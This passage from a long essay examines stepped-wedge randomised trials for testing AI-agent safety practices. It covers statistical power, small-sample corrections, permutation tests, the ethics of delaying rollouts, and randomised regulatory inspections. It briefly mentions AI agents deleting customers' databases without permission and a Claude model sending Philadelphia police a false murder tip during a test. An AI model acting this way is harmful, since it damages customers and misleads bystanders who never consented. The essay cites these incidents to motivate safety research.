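Here $\sigma_e^2$ is the variance of single observations within a cluster, and $\tau^2$ is measured on the same scale. If each invented team runs 10,000 agent sessions a quarter and about 4 contain an incident, the intraclass correlation is only about 0.0001. It looks negligible, but the variance of a team's quarterly total is larger than it would be for independent sessions by a factor of

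$$1+(N-1)\rho = 1+9{,}999\times0.0001\approx2$$

where $N$ is the number of sessions. An analyst who treated the sessions as independent would be wrong about the variance by a factor of two.

The correlation also affects which design is better. Suppose the company instead gives six teams the step in quarter 2 and leaves the other six without it until the end, with quarter 1 as a baseline. This parallel trial has a standard error of 1, so the smallest fall it can detect is 70%, compared with 63% for the stepped wedge. If the variance between teams is 1 instead of 4, the smallest detectable fall is 54% for the parallel trial and 58% for the stepped wedge. The two designs are equally precise when the variance is about 1.7. The stepped wedge does better when teams are very different because it makes more use of each team's own earlier quarters. Baio and colleagues likewise found that the stepped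 wedge needed fewer clusters when the intraclass correlation was above about 0.1, and that the two designs needed similar numbers at low correlations.

### Rare incidents

Suppose incidents are ten times rarer, so that an untreated team has 0.4 a quarter, and teams differ by the same percentages as before. The smallest detectable fall is then 0.7 incidents per team per quarter, which is more than there are to prevent. Power to detect a halving drops from 61% to 12%, and raising it to 80% would take about 145 teams. (The formula is too gloomy about a step that stops incidents completely, since a long run of zeros after adoption would be convincing. Few practices are that good.)

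Counting more frequent outcomes lets a trial detect much smaller changes. If the company counts something that happens 40 times per team per quarter, such as a well-chosen kind of near miss, it can detect a fall as small as 21%. But if each team's underlying rate also varies independently by about 25% from quarter to quarter, the smallest detectable fall is 38%. Even an unlimited number of events would only lower that to about 33%, because extra events can't average out disturbances that affect a whole team.

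More teams can average them out. In an example from *Factors affecting power in stepped wedge trials when the treatment effect varies* (Kenny, Voldal and colleagues, 2025 preprint), a trial with 20 clusters has 62% power. Doubling the number of people observed in each cluster raises this to 83%, while doubling the number of clusters raises it to 89%. The company can't easily create more teams, and splitting the existing ones would increase spillover. A trial with few teams would not be unusual, since half of the stepped-wedge trials in a 2016 review cited by *Highly Efficient Stepped Wedge Designs for Clusters of Unequal Size* (2018) had 17 clusters or fewer.

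Several companies could pool their results. If six companies like the invented one each ran a trial and averaged their estimates, they could detect a fall of 26%. They would need to share only their estimates and standard errors, not their incident records, but they would have to agree on what counts as an incident and test much the same practice. Where a practice allows it, companies can avoid the shortage of teams by randomising single actions instead.

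Starting one team at a time helps less. Hussey and Hughes found that power was highest when each cluster started on its own date, but mostly because each extra step in their trial added a round of testing. The invented company counts incidents continuously, so extra steps would not give it more incidents to count. Starting its teams one at a time over the same 15 months would lower the smallest detectable fall from 63% to 59%.

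### The cost of letting the effect change

The calculations so far use the constant-effect model. The exposure-time model, which lets the effect change after adoption, roughly doubles the variance of the average effect and raises the smallest detectable fall from 63% to 90%. For the fourth quarter of exposure alone, the smallest detectable fall is 6.1 incidents per team, which is more than the 4 incidents a team has.

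*Factors affecting power in stepped wedge trials when the treatment effect varies* (Kenny, Voldal and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across many designs, a trial whose analysis does not assume a constant effect commonly needs 1.5 to 3 times the sample, and often much more, to keep 90% power. The preprint had put the range at 2.5 to 3. The larger sample is needed even when the effect really is constant. According to US NIH guidance, it is prudent to assume that effects will vary unless there is evidence otherwise, and the NIH's online calculator allows for this.

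How many more teams a trial needs depends on which effects the company wants to average. In one design with six sequences, Kenny and colleagues found that a trial needed 1.7 times as many clusters to estimate the average effect over all six periods of exposure, but only 1.1 times as many for the first three periods, which more clusters reach. A company with few teams could therefore make the average effect over the first two quarters its main result and treat later effects as exploratory, provided it decides this in advance.

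Earlier records are also valuable. In another six-sequence example, adding one period before anyone adopted raised power from 70% to about 78%, and adding three raised it to about 88%. Adding periods after everyone had adopted barely helped. The table gives the smallest detectable fall for several versions of the invented trial, all with 12 teams and a variance of 4 both within and between teams:

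| Design | Constant-effect model | Exposure-time model, average over four quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Stepped wedge | 63% | 90% |
| Stepped wedge with a further year of earlier records | 57% | 73% |
| Hybrid: four teams wait until the end, eight adopt in pairs | 59% | 73% |
| Parallel trial | 70% | 70% |

If the company already has reliable incident records, adding the extra year takes almost no work. It may help less than the table suggests, because a team's record from two years ago, when models were much weaker, may not predict its current incidents well. The parallel trial is the most precise of the four under the exposure-time model, and using that model does not reduce its precision.

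Halkiewicz and Alexeev give an example with 24 clusters, at most six of which could start in any period. A hybrid design that held back four clusters reduced the variance of the exposure-time estimate by a third. The most precise designs held back 11 to 13 clusters and started most of the others early, so they were close to parallel trials.

The staircase design instead reduces measurement by recording incidents only shortly before and after each sequence adopts the practice. With one quarter on either side, the invented company would audit 24 team-quarters instead of 60. The smallest fall it could detect in the first quarter of exposure would be 76%, compared with 66% if it audited everything. That loss of sensitivity is worth accepting if people have to read logs by hand, but there is no reason to discard counts an automatic tool has already made. The design also provides no estimate for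 later quarters of exposure.

A batched design runs several smaller stepped wedges that start at different times, each with its own period effects. If only eight of the 12 teams are ready, they can begin now, with two teams in each sequence, and the other four can form a second batch next year. According to the variance formula, the combined estimate is as precise as one from a single 12-team trial. The combined estimate assumes that the safety practice works equally well in both batches, which might not be true after a year of new models.

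### Why ordinary standard errors are too small

All these figures treat the variances as known, but the company has to estimate them from the same 12 teams. If the estimated variance between teams is 4, the 95% interval for the true value runs from about 2 to 11.5, even if chance variation within teams adds no error. When an estimated variance is too low, the standard error is too small and a chance difference can look significant.

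The simplest remedy is to replace the threshold of 1.96 standard errors with one from the t distribution, which allows for a poorly estimated variance. With 12 teams, the common rule of "clusters minus two" gives 10 degrees of freedom and a threshold of 2.23. Keeping 1.96 would raise the rate of false alarms from 5% to about 8%. But the stricter threshold raises the smallest fall the trial can detect from 63% to about 69%.

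False alarms can be too frequent even with twice as many clusters. Hussey and Hughes simulated trials of a scheme that had no effect, each run in 24 counties. Two standard methods for analysing individual records found a significant effect in 8.4% and 7.6% of the trials. Both rates returned to about 5% when the standard error was calculated with a jackknife, which leaves out one cluster at a time and measures how much the result varies.

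Analysts often use "robust" standard errors, which stay valid in large trials even if the model is wrong about how a cluster's results are correlated. These rely on residuals, the gaps between the data and the fitted model. With few clusters, the fitted model follows each cluster's data too closely, so the residuals are too small and so are the standard errors. Several corrections enlarge them. Ouyang, Taljaard and colleagues (2026), in *Which Small-Sample Correction Should Be Used When Analyzing Stepped-Wedge Designs*, compared the main ones for the exposure-time model, while Ouyang and Wong, with a colleague, tested other methods on trials with few clusters of unequal size:

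| Method | How it works | Result in simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Satterthwaite | Estimates the degrees of freedom from the data | Too many false alarms |
| Kenward–Roger | Also enlarges the ordinary standard error | Too cautious, so it misses real effects |
| Mancl–DeRouen | Enlarges each cluster's residuals according to its influence on the fit | Most consistent for continuous outcomes, with clusters minus two; can be unstable with one cluster per sequence |
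| Morel–Bokossa–Neerchal | Adds an amount that shrinks as clusters increase | The only consistently reliable choice for yes-or-no outcomes |

No correction made inference about the effect at the longest exposure time reliable. Ouyang and colleagues simulated continuous and yes-or-no outcomes, not counts such as quarterly incidents, so the correction that performed best may not suit the company's trial. The company can instead simulate its own trial, as Baio and colleagues advise. The analyst generates thousands of sets of invented counts, analyses each one exactly as planned for the real data, and records how often the result is significant. This proportion gives the power when the counts are generated with a real effect, and the rate of false alarms when they are generated with none.

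### Reshuffling the adoption dates

A permutation test doesn't need a standard error. If the step does nothing, each team would have had the same incidents whenever it adopted the step, so the company can calculate how often a different random order of adoption would have produced a result at least as large as the one observed.

In quarter 3 alone, six teams have the step and six are waiting. Suppose the first six have 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 5 incidents, an average of 2.3, and the other six have 3, 4, 4, 5, 6 and 8, an average of 5. There are 924 ways to divide 12 teams into two groups of six. In 14 of them, the group labelled as having the step has no more than 14 incidents in total, which is the number it actually had. In another 14, the difference is at least as large in the opposite direction. The p-value is therefore 28/924, or 3%.

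For the whole trial, the company keeps every team's five counts unchanged and reshuffles which teams belong to which sequence. A computer can recalculate the estimate for all 369,600 possible assignments, or for a random 10,000 of them. The company can use any estimate, including the constant-effect model's, and the false-alarm rate is right even if that model is wrong. Ouyang and colleagues mention versions based on comparisons within each period, which rely little on assumptions about correlation.

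The reshuffling has to follow the original draw, so if the company drew lots separately within each product, it must also reshuffle within each product. The test also needs enough possible orders. Four teams adopting one at a time have only 24 possible orders, so the p-value can never be below 1/24, or about 4%.

The company can get a confidence interval by testing other effect sizes in the same way. For example, to test whether the step prevents exactly one incident per team per quarter, it adds one incident back to every team-quarter with the step and reshuffles again. The interval contains every value that the test doesn't reject. Unlike the test of no effect, this method requires an assumption about how the effect changes with exposure.

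A permutation test gives a valid p-value, but a trial with 12 teams still provides less information than one with 76. The test also can't restore power lost to an unlucky draw. *The randomization-induced risk of a trial failing to attain its target power* points out that when clusters differ in size, the power a trial attains can vary substantially with the order drawn. The company can reduce this risk by giving each sequence a mix of busy and quiet teams.

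### Whether a weak trial is better than none

A small trial is most worth running when the rollout will be staggered anyway. Hargreaves and colleagues argue that a stepped wedge then provides better evidence than most non-randomised evaluations. Drawing lots to decide the order in which teams start adds almost no work. Without it, the company would probably use a before-and-after comparison, which has a smaller standard error but may be badly biased. Even a trial with 12 teams would very probably detect the effect if the practice doubled incidents. An inconclusive estimate can still be pooled with other results later if the company publishes it.

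However, a trial can take a lot of work and still not show whether a practice works. *HELP! Problems in executing a pragmatic, randomized, stepped wedge trial* describes a test of a programme to prevent delirium in older hospital patients. Results varied widely between clusters, too few patients enrolled, and data quality was limited, so the researchers could not validly conclude whether the programme worked. The IMPACT Collaboratory's *Substantial risks associated with few clusters* (2016) adds that results from a handful of clusters may not apply elsewhere.

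Weak trials also exaggerate the effects they find. If the step really prevents one incident per team per quarter, only estimates of at least 1.75 will be significant in the invented trial, and the significant estimates will average about 2.25. A company that announces only its significant results would, on average, report more than twice the real benefit.

The opposite error is to read "no significant effect" as "no effect". Even if the step halves incidents, 39% of such trials will find nothing significant. Suppose the company initially thinks the step is equally likely to halve incidents or do nothing. A non-significant result should lower its probability of a halving from 50% to about 29%. If the possibilities are instead that the step cuts incidents by a quarter or does nothing, the probability of a cut should fall only from 50% to 46%, so the company has learned almost nothing about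 whether the step works.

Reporting the interval makes this mistake much less likely. If a review step is estimated to prevent one incident per quarter, with a standard error of 0.89, the 95% interval under the stricter threshold runs from three incidents prevented to one added. That evidence is too weak to justify either abandoning the review step or promoting it.

Drawing lots therefore seems worthwhile if a company already planned to stagger its rollout, can count incidents cheaply, and commits beforehand to publishing the interval whatever the result. Slowing the rollout or paying for a year of manual audits would be harder to justify for a trial with 20% power. The money would probably do more good in a joint trial with other companies.

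## Whether some teams may be made to wait

Under the invented company's schedule, nine teams go without the review step in quarter 2, six in quarter 3 and three in quarter 4, a total of 18 team-quarters. If the step prevents one incident per team per quarter, the wait leads to 18 incidents that the step would have prevented, and the people harmed may never learn that there was a trial. Researchers usually defend the wait by arguing that every cluster gets the practice eventually, that they can't serve everyone at once, or that nobody yet knows whether the practice works. These defences are in tension, since one assumes that the practice helps and another that nobody knows whether it does.

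### Everyone gets it in the end

One defence of stepped wedge trials is that it is wrong to deny people something that will probably help them, and these trials deny it to nobody because every cluster has the practice by the end. On this view, a stepped wedge is acceptable even where a permanent control group would not be. Brown and Lilford presented the design as particularly relevant when researchers expect a treatment to do more good than harm. *Deciphering assumptions about stepped wedge designs* (Doussau and Grady, 2016) links its popularity during the Ebola epidemic to concern about leaving some people without treatment. Prost, Binik and colleagues (2015) examined 31 published results and plans in *Logistic, ethical, and political dimensions of stepped wedge trials*, and found that 13 justified the design by saying that everyone would get the treatment.

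Critics reply that delaying a treatment is a way of withholding it. Prost and colleagues see no ethical argument for letting researchers deprive people of an effective treatment temporarily but not permanently. They add that even if a cluster is promised the treatment, people in it may leave before its turn comes. In the invented company, a customer whose database an agent deletes in quarter 3 gains nothing when the team adopts the review step in quarter 5. *Stepped wedge randomised controlled trials*, a review of trials from 2010 to 2014, similarly distinguishes an Ebola vaccine, which may still reach everyone in the trial, from a treatment, which may come too late for those who are waiting.

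Defenders can answer that the control group in a parallel trial often gets nothing. Prost and colleagues accept this, because money and time tend to run out before anyone extends a successful treatment to the control group. But that is a reason to doubt that organisers will keep their promises, and a company that controls its own teams can run a parallel trial and promise the other six the step as soon as it proves useful.

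Promising the step to every team also makes the trial harder to justify. If the company already knows that the step helps, it can hardly justify making teams wait just to measure by how much. If it doesn't know, it shouldn't promise the step to all 12 teams, because a harmful step would then reach twice as many teams as in a parallel trial. The promise does make the trial easier to accept, since teams accept a late date more readily than no date. Prost and colleagues conclude that the best arguments for the design are logistic and political, not ethical.

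### Somebody has to go last

Suppose the company's trainers can handle only three teams a quarter. Nine teams will then lack the step in quarter 2 whatever the company decides. The trial doesn't cause that wait, since the lottery only decides which nine teams it falls on, and drawing lots is fair if all the teams have an equal claim. Prost and colleagues found that phasing the rollout was the main reason, or an important one, for choosing the design in 20 of 37 trials. In Burkina Faso, for example, a health insurance scheme could not have started in all 33 areas at once.

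But some teams may have a stronger claim to go first. Suppose three of the 12 teams have 7 incidents each per quarter, the other nine have 3 each, and the step prevents 25% of them. If the riskiest teams go first, the company will have 13.5 preventable incidents while teams wait. With a random order, it will have 18 on average, or 4.5 more.

That calculation depends on the company knowing which teams are riskiest. A high incident count last quarter may reflect bad luck, or a team that notices more of its incidents. Managers may also favour the teams they like. These are decent reasons for a lottery when the evidence of risk is weak, but poor ones when three teams run agents that can move customers' money and the others run agents that write documentation.

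The company can treat those three teams first and draw lots among the other nine, which still leaves 1,680 possible orders. It will then learn less about the teams it worries about most. It could instead hold a weighted lottery that gives risky teams better odds of an early date, and correct for the known odds in the analysis. Diakite, Mooring and colleagues (2016), in *Novel Ordered Stepped-Wedge Cluster Trial Designs for Detecting Ebola Vaccine Efficacy*, went further and proposed setting the order with a model of the epidemic. That gives predicted risk priority over chance, but loses the protection of a fully random order.

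Trials can also slow a rollout down. Prost and colleagues describe teams that had to check whether they had recruited enough patients in one step before starting the next, so that delays accumulated. The table counts the team-quarters of waiting from quarter 2 to quarter 5 in the invented company, and how many of them the trial adds to the fastest rollout that the trainers could manage:

| Design | Total waiting | Added by the trial if trainers can take three teams a quarter | Added if they can take six |
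|---|---|---|---|
| Stepped wedge | 18 | 0 | 12 |
| Hybrid: four teams wait until the end, eight adopt in pairs | 28 | 10 | 22 |
| Parallel trial | 24 | Not possible | 18 |

Limited training capacity justifies making teams wait only as long as they would have to wait without the trial. The hybrid and parallel designs cope better with effects that change after adoption, but both make some teams wait longer than that. So does the stepped wedge if the trainers have time to spare. No team has the step in the first quarter. If the trainers could have started then, the trial delays all 12 teams by a quarter, and the company should use its earlier records as the baseline instead.

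A staggered trial can also start sooner. *Choices in vaccine trial design in epidemics of emerging infections* points out that researchers who phase a vaccine in can begin before they are ready everywhere.

The capacity argument is strongest when an organisation has already decided to adopt a practice everywhere, because a lottery then improves the evidence without making anyone wait longer. Prost and colleagues call this argument powerful, but they found it in only one of the 31 published results and plans.

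### Nobody knows whether it works

Equipoise is uncertainty among informed people about whether a practice does more good than harm. The argument is that if informed people are divided, nobody knowingly gives the worse option to either the teams that adopt the practice or the teams that wait. People could reasonably be divided about the review step. Reviewers might catch dangerous requests, or they might approve everything unread while engineers grow careless because they assume somebody else is checking.

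Critics of stepped-wedge trials ask why an unproven practice should reach everyone. The people who run these trials seldom sound uncertain that the practice works. "We thought it was good, but we didn't know how good," one told Prost and colleagues. Some researchers have concluded that equipoise, or uncertainty about a treatment's merits, is the wrong standard for public health, and that randomising is a fair way to share out something scarce. Prost and colleagues disagree, because without equipoise nothing would stop a trial from making people wait for a treatment already known to be better. They argue that the uncertainty can concern the size of the effect, the cost, the balance of benefit and harm, or whether the practice works in a particular setting.

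Uncertainty about the size of a practice's effect justifies making some teams wait only if the practice has drawbacks. If the review step had none and everyone agreed that it prevented either one or two incidents a quarter, every team should have it now. Suppose instead that it takes 100 hours of staff time per team per quarter, which is worthwhile to prevent one incident but not to prevent a tenth of one. Whether the step does more good than harm then depends on the size of its effect. The company is a poor judge of this, because it saves the 100 hours when a team waits, while customers and outsiders suffer many of the incidents.

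The company doesn't have to commit in advance to giving every team the step. The comparison with waiting teams ends in quarter 4, so the company can look at the results then and give the last three teams the step unless the evidence is against it. If it is, those teams can keep waiting and serve as a control group for quarter 5 as well.

### Objecting to the experiment itself

Some people dislike an experiment even when they would accept anything it might assign them. In *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) asked 413 people about an imaginary hospital director who wants to reduce catheter infections with a safety checklist. Each participant read one of three versions, in which the director had the checklist printed on doctors' badges, put it on posters, or ran an experiment comparing the two. On a scale from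 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate), the average rating was 3.93 for the badges, 4.35 for the posters and 2.74 for the experiment.

Meyer and colleagues ran 16 studies with 5,873 participants and found the same pattern in eight of nine areas of policy, though it was often weaker. Healthcare workers reacted much as the public did. In the four experiments whose comments the researchers classified, 18% of those who read about an experiment complained that nobody had asked for consent or given notice. Fewer than 1% of those who read about a single policy made that complaint, although the director in that case hadn't asked anyone either.

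Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, objected that this pattern can arise without any dislike of experiments. If 30% of people object to badges and a different 30% object to posters, then 60% will object to something in an experiment that uses both. For seven of the nine areas, they estimated how each participant would have rated whichever of the two policies they liked less. These ratings averaged 3.44, against 3.48 for the experiment. They also thought the checklist story was unfair, because only the experimental version reveals that the director had two ways to save lives and gave each patient only one.

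Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, answered the statistical point by having 1,955 people rate both policies and the experiment. In four of five stories, people on average rated the experiment below their own less-preferred policy. Across the five, 24% of participants objected to the experiment but to neither policy. However, 37% ranked the experiment best of the three options, so opinion was more divided than hostile.

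The dispute has continued. Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb* describes seven studies by Nina Mazar, Christian Elbæk and Panagiotis Mitkidis, who found the aversion when they copied an original study exactly but not in six versions with new wording and more ways to respond. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, replied that the six versions changed too many things at once to show which mattered, and that some of the measures did show the aversion. Vogt, Heck and colleagues, in *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials*, surveyed 2,149 clinicians and 2,909 members of the public. Depending on the story, 28% to 57% rated the experiment below both of the options it compared, and 6% to 35% rated it above both. The aversion seems to exist, and to depend heavily on what people read.

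People's choices may also differ from their moral judgements. *Revealed preferences for policy experiments* (Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse, 2025) tested this with a German programme that helps poor households replace old refrigerators. When participants were asked which way of promoting the programme was morally best, 39% picked an experiment comparing two methods. In a separate group of 500, who knew that their choice might decide what happened to 200 real households, 72% chose the experiment. But the methods were only a letter and a reminder placed inside the refrigerator, and participants could earn money from what the experiment revealed. People might be less willing to experiment with something that prevents serious harm.

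None of these studies settles whether teams may be made to wait. They mostly compare two active policies, whereas a stepped wedge compares having a practice now with having it later. Somebody who understands experiments could still object to getting a useful practice last. For the invented company, the research is mainly a warning about incentives, since giving everyone an untested review step will probably draw fewer complaints than testing it.

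### The Michigan checklist

American regulators once treated a real checklist much as those participants treated the imaginary one. Peter Pronovost of Johns Hopkins University led a project in Michigan to prevent infections from catheters in 103 intensive-care units. According to The Hospitalist's *SHM Challenge OHRP's Checklist Ruling*, the five steps on the checklist, such as washing hands and cleaning the patient's skin, were already known to work. The researchers wanted to find out whether a checklist would get busy staff to carry them out. They didn't randomise anything or make any unit wait for the sake of a comparison.

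Foubister, writing for the Commonwealth Fund, notes that Pronovost submitted the project to the university's ethics board before it began. The board classified it as exempt from full review, so the researchers did not seek consent. American Medical News (2008) reported that the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), the federal agency that enforces the rules on research with people, then received an anonymous complaint.

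In a letter to Johns Hopkins, OHRP (2007) ruled that the project was research on human subjects, had needed full approval, and should have had consent or a proper waiver. It considered both the patients and the staff who treated them to be subjects. In a letter to the Michigan hospital association the same day, OHRP (2007) noted that the association had told hospitals to immediately suspend all project activities until ethics boards approved them. *Quest for excellence hits ethical impasse* reports that Atul Gawande called the agency's decision "bizarre and dangerous" in the *New York Times*.

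The case ended in February 2008, when OHRP (2008) agreed that Johns Hopkins was no longer doing research on human subjects, because the hospitals were by then using the checklist purely for patient care and sending the university only data that did not identify anyone. The agency added that the original project would probably have qualified for a faster review and a waiver of consent. A week later, the *New England Journal of Medicine* published two pieces on the controversy. One defended waiving consent for low-risk research where asking everyone is impractical. According to Relias Media's *Here's how the Johns Hopkins and OHRP controversy unfolded*, the other argued that extra bureaucracy would expose patients to more harm than it prevented.

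The critics had the stronger argument about the suspension, because a hospital that introduced the same checklist without tracking the results would not have needed approval. The rules therefore restricted measurement rather than risk to patients. But a quick review with a waiver would have taken little effort at the start and would have prevented the suspension. An AI company could adopt the same kind of review even where no law requires it. The federal rules applied to Johns Hopkins because the project had federal funding, so they will often not cover a trial that a company pays for itself.

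### Engineers, customers and bystanders

*Ottawa Statement on the Ethical Design and Conduct of Cluster Randomized Trials* (Weijer, Grimshaw and colleagues, 2012) was the first international guidance on the ethics of cluster trials. It counts three groups as participants: the people meant to receive a practice, those whose surroundings the researchers deliberately change, and those whom the researchers question or identify in their data. An ethics committee may waive consent if the trial would otherwise be infeasible and adds no more than minimal risk. A manager or other gatekeeper can give permission for a cluster to take part but can't consent on behalf of its members.

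In the invented trial, the engineers are clearly participants. Their employer could impose an approval screen on all of them without asking, so it hardly needs their consent to start some in April and others in July. But the trial also creates a record of whose agents caused incidents, which a manager might use when deciding on pay or dismissal. Asking for consent is a weak protection, because it is hard to refuse one's employer. The Ottawa Statement tells ethics committees to take special care with people whose place in a hierarchy makes it hard to choose freely. Keeping individual results from managers and reporting only totals for groups of teams would help more.

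Customers are freer to leave but usually know less. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* notes that social media platforms test variations on their users without asking them and usually without telling them. The risk is normally minimal, but people may disagree about what counts as minimal. Nautilus' *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous* recalls that an experiment became infamous after Facebook and scientists at Cornell adjusted the emotional tone of posts shown to some 700,000 users for a week.

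If the invented company randomised when customers got tighter default permissions, it could tell all of them that the change was coming in stages and let anyone have it early on request. Early requests would weaken the comparison between customers who had the change and those still waiting. If the company was afraid to tell customers because most would demand the change at once, it would know that they don't consider the risk of waiting minimal. It might still have good reason not to publish a list of the customers who were waiting, since attackers could use it.

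Bystanders can't consent to a test or withdraw from it. The Philadelphia police, who received a false murder tip from a Claude model, had no part in the test that produced it. Under the Ottawa Statement's definition, bystanders often aren't participants, because nobody aims the practice at them or collects data about them, yet they may bear most of the risk while teams wait for the practice.

A company could point out that bystanders never consented to its ordinary operations either. If the trial leaves them no worse off than the rollout the company would otherwise have carried out, it is hard to say how it wrongs them. But their protection then depends on what that rollout would have been, and a slow or careless company could set that standard very low. Someone without a stake in the answer has to judge whether the schedule is reasonable.

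### A doubtful course and an urgent fix

The first of two more invented practices is a half-day course that teaches engineers to recognise and report incidents. Nobody knows whether it helps. It might bring problems to light sooner, or engineers might forget it in a month. The phishing lessons at UC San Diego Health show how little training can achieve. The company has enough instructors to train three teams a quarter.

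The company may make teams wait in this case because informed people disagree about the course, waiting teams keep their existing reporting channels, and a lottery delays nobody beyond what the shortage of instructors requires. The company needn't ask engineers for consent to attend, but it should promise not to punish anyone for the reports that the trial counts. It also needs a way to count incidents that doesn't depend on those reports. These reasons for allowing the wait don't depend on every team eventually getting the course, which wouldn't benefit the last three teams if it turned out to be useless.

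The other practice is a fix for a flaw that lets agents delete customers' databases without permission. Engineers have reproduced the flaw, the fix blocks it every time in tests, and the company can install the fix for all 12 teams in an afternoon. In a stepped wedge, teams would wait a combined 18 quarters for the fix. If the flaw has a 2% chance per team per quarter of destroying a customer's data, the chance of at least one such loss during the wait is about 30%.

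None of the three arguments for making teams wait applies to the fix. Making every team safe by quarter 5 does not help a customer who has already lost a database, the company has capacity to spare, and nobody doubts that the fix works. The company should install it everywhere, just as Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations at once. It can still try the fix on one system for an hour to check that it breaks nothing. If it wants to learn more, it can install the fix everywhere and randomise an additional measure, such as which of two alerts engineers receive when an agent attempts a deletion.

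### Conditions for waiting

The review step lies between these cases, so the company has to establish that its net benefit is really uncertain. Before the trial, it could ask engineers, safety staff and outside experts separately how likely they think the step is to do more good than harm. Answers spread between 30% and 80% would be good evidence of equipoise. If nearly everyone said 95%, the company should roll the step out as fast as it can, and draw lots only for delays that it can't avoid. The trial must also have enough statistical power to reduce the uncertainty, because otherwise people would bear a risk for very little knowledge.

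Teams with severe hazards should be exempt from waiting even when people doubt that a practice works. Suppose a team has a 1% chance each year of causing a loss of $100 million, and a $10,000 safeguard has only a 20% chance of preventing it. The expected saving is $200,000, so the safeguard is worth buying even though it probably wouldn't prevent the loss. Equipoise depends on the balance of good and harm, so a cheap safeguard against a disaster can upset it long before anyone has proved that the safeguard works. The exemption should also apply during the trial. If a waiting team discovers a severe hazard that the review step could address, it should get the step immediately, and analysts can still count the team by the start date it was assigned.

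A stopping rule states in advance which results will end the trial early. In Guinea in 2015, researchers randomly chose whether to vaccinate the contacts of Ebola patients at once or 21 days later, and stopped making anyone wait after an interim analysis showed strong protection. A company can do the same only if it can speed up the rollout. If the trainers are already working at full capacity, favorable results in quarter 3 won't get the practice to the last teams any sooner.

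Repeated checking raises the chance of a false positive. If the company tests for an effect at the end of each of four quarters, using the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors each time, a useless step has about a 13% chance of appearing to have an effect at least once. Raising the threshold to about 2.36 at every check brings this back to 5%. For signs of harm, the company might reasonably keep the lower threshold, because pausing a harmless step does less damage than continuing with a dangerous one.

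But statistical rules detect only large harms in a trial of this size. After quarter 2, with three adopting teams and nine waiting, the difference between the two groups has a standard error of about 1.6 incidents. A step that doubled incidents from 4 to 8 would cross the lower threshold at most about 69% of the time, and one that added a single incident would do so about 9% of the time. The rule therefore needs a second trigger that doesn't depend on averages. Any severe incident that the step may have caused, or that it would probably have prevented in a waiting team, should lead to an immediate decision on whether to continue.

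The people running the rollout shouldn't decide alone whether some teams may be made to wait. Researchers in a Scottish prescribing trial told Prost and colleagues that they could see how each medical practice was doing and would have been tempted to adjust the programme if it seemed to be failing. They therefore wrote down in advance what they would do at every stage. The temptation is stronger at an AI company, where managers may want a successful trial or an excuse to drop an expensive safety practice. Two or three reviewers from outside the company could approve the schedule, see the interim results before management does, and order a pause. At least one should represent bystanders, and none should lose pay or future work for stopping the trial.

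## What regulators could test

A regulator can decide when hundreds of companies must start a safety practice, far more than the 12 teams in the invented company. Most rules take effect for everyone on the same day, which leaves only a before-and-after comparison. If a regulator instead phases a rule in and randomly chooses the order in which companies start, the rollout can be studied as a stepped-wedge trial with companies as the clusters.

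Suppose a regulator requires 240 companies that use AI agents to add a review step, and randomly assigns them to four groups of 60, with one group starting each quarter. If each company has as many incidents as one of the invented teams, and incidents vary as much across companies as across those teams, the constant-effect model could detect a fall in incidents as small as 14%, compared with 63% for 12 teams. If each company has a tenth as many incidents, the smallest fall it could detect is 39%.

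A regulator that can inspect only some firms each year can choose them by lottery and compare them with the eligible firms it didn't choose. It can also require large companies to randomise the order in which their teams adopt a practice, and to report the results.

### Inspections by lottery

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency randomly chose some firms in dangerous industries to inspect. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 of these firms with 409 others. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, Levine (2012) told a committee of the US Congress that inspections had reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%. The effect seemed to last at least five years.

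The evidence that inspections did no economic harm is stronger for employment than for sales. Employment was 2.7% higher in inspected firms than in uninspected ones, with a 95% interval from −0.5% to 5.8%, which makes a substantial loss of jobs unlikely. For sales the interval ran from −8.4% to 8.8%, so inspections could have reduced sales substantially without the study detecting it.

Levine and his co-authors counted injuries using workers' compensation claims, because inspections don't change the incentive to file one. Firms must also keep injury logs, but inspectors often find the logs incomplete and order firms to keep fuller ones, so an inspection can raise the recorded injury rate without anyone getting hurt. After the federal government fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor records in the late 1980s, the injury rates reported by very large manufacturing plants more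 than doubled. An AI regulator would likewise need a measure whose reporting its rule doesn't change, such as insurance claims or tests that it plants itself.

Despite its title, the study was only partly randomised. The agency drew the inspected firms at random, but the researchers didn't have the list it drew them from, so they picked comparison firms of similar size in the same industry and region. Inspectors also had some discretion to skip firms the lottery had chosen, and some of those may have ended up in the comparison group. The Department of Labor therefore rates the study's causal evidence as "moderate" in a review also titled *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*. The agency could have prevented this problem by keeping a copy of the list it drew firms from.

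The same three researchers later studied a real lottery that the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) ran among 13,251 of the country's most hazardous workplaces between 2001 and 2010. Workplaces chosen for inspection had 3% fewer serious injuries over that year and the next three (p = 0.07), according to *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the work. That p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 6% to a negligible rise.

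The 3% is an intention-to-treat figure. Inspectors reached only about 80% of the workplaces that the lottery chose, and within three years they had also visited 24% of those it hadn't chosen. Dividing 3% by the difference between these shares gives a rough effect of 5% per inspection. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, put the effect at 9%, or 2.4 serious injuries per inspection, over five years. The two results cover different periods and needn't conflict, but the 3% came from an analysis that the researchers had registered in advance, so I would give it more weight.<br>

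The injury counts in the federal trial also came from administrative data, including OSHA's own. If inspections led to fuller records there too, the true fall in injuries was larger than 3%. Neither study measures deterrence, since firms that might be inspected next year may already be taking more care. Johnson and colleagues also used the lottery to estimate which workplaces gain most from a visit, which they could not have done with an ordinary inspection programme. They calculated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting those workplaces first.

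### The short-selling pilot

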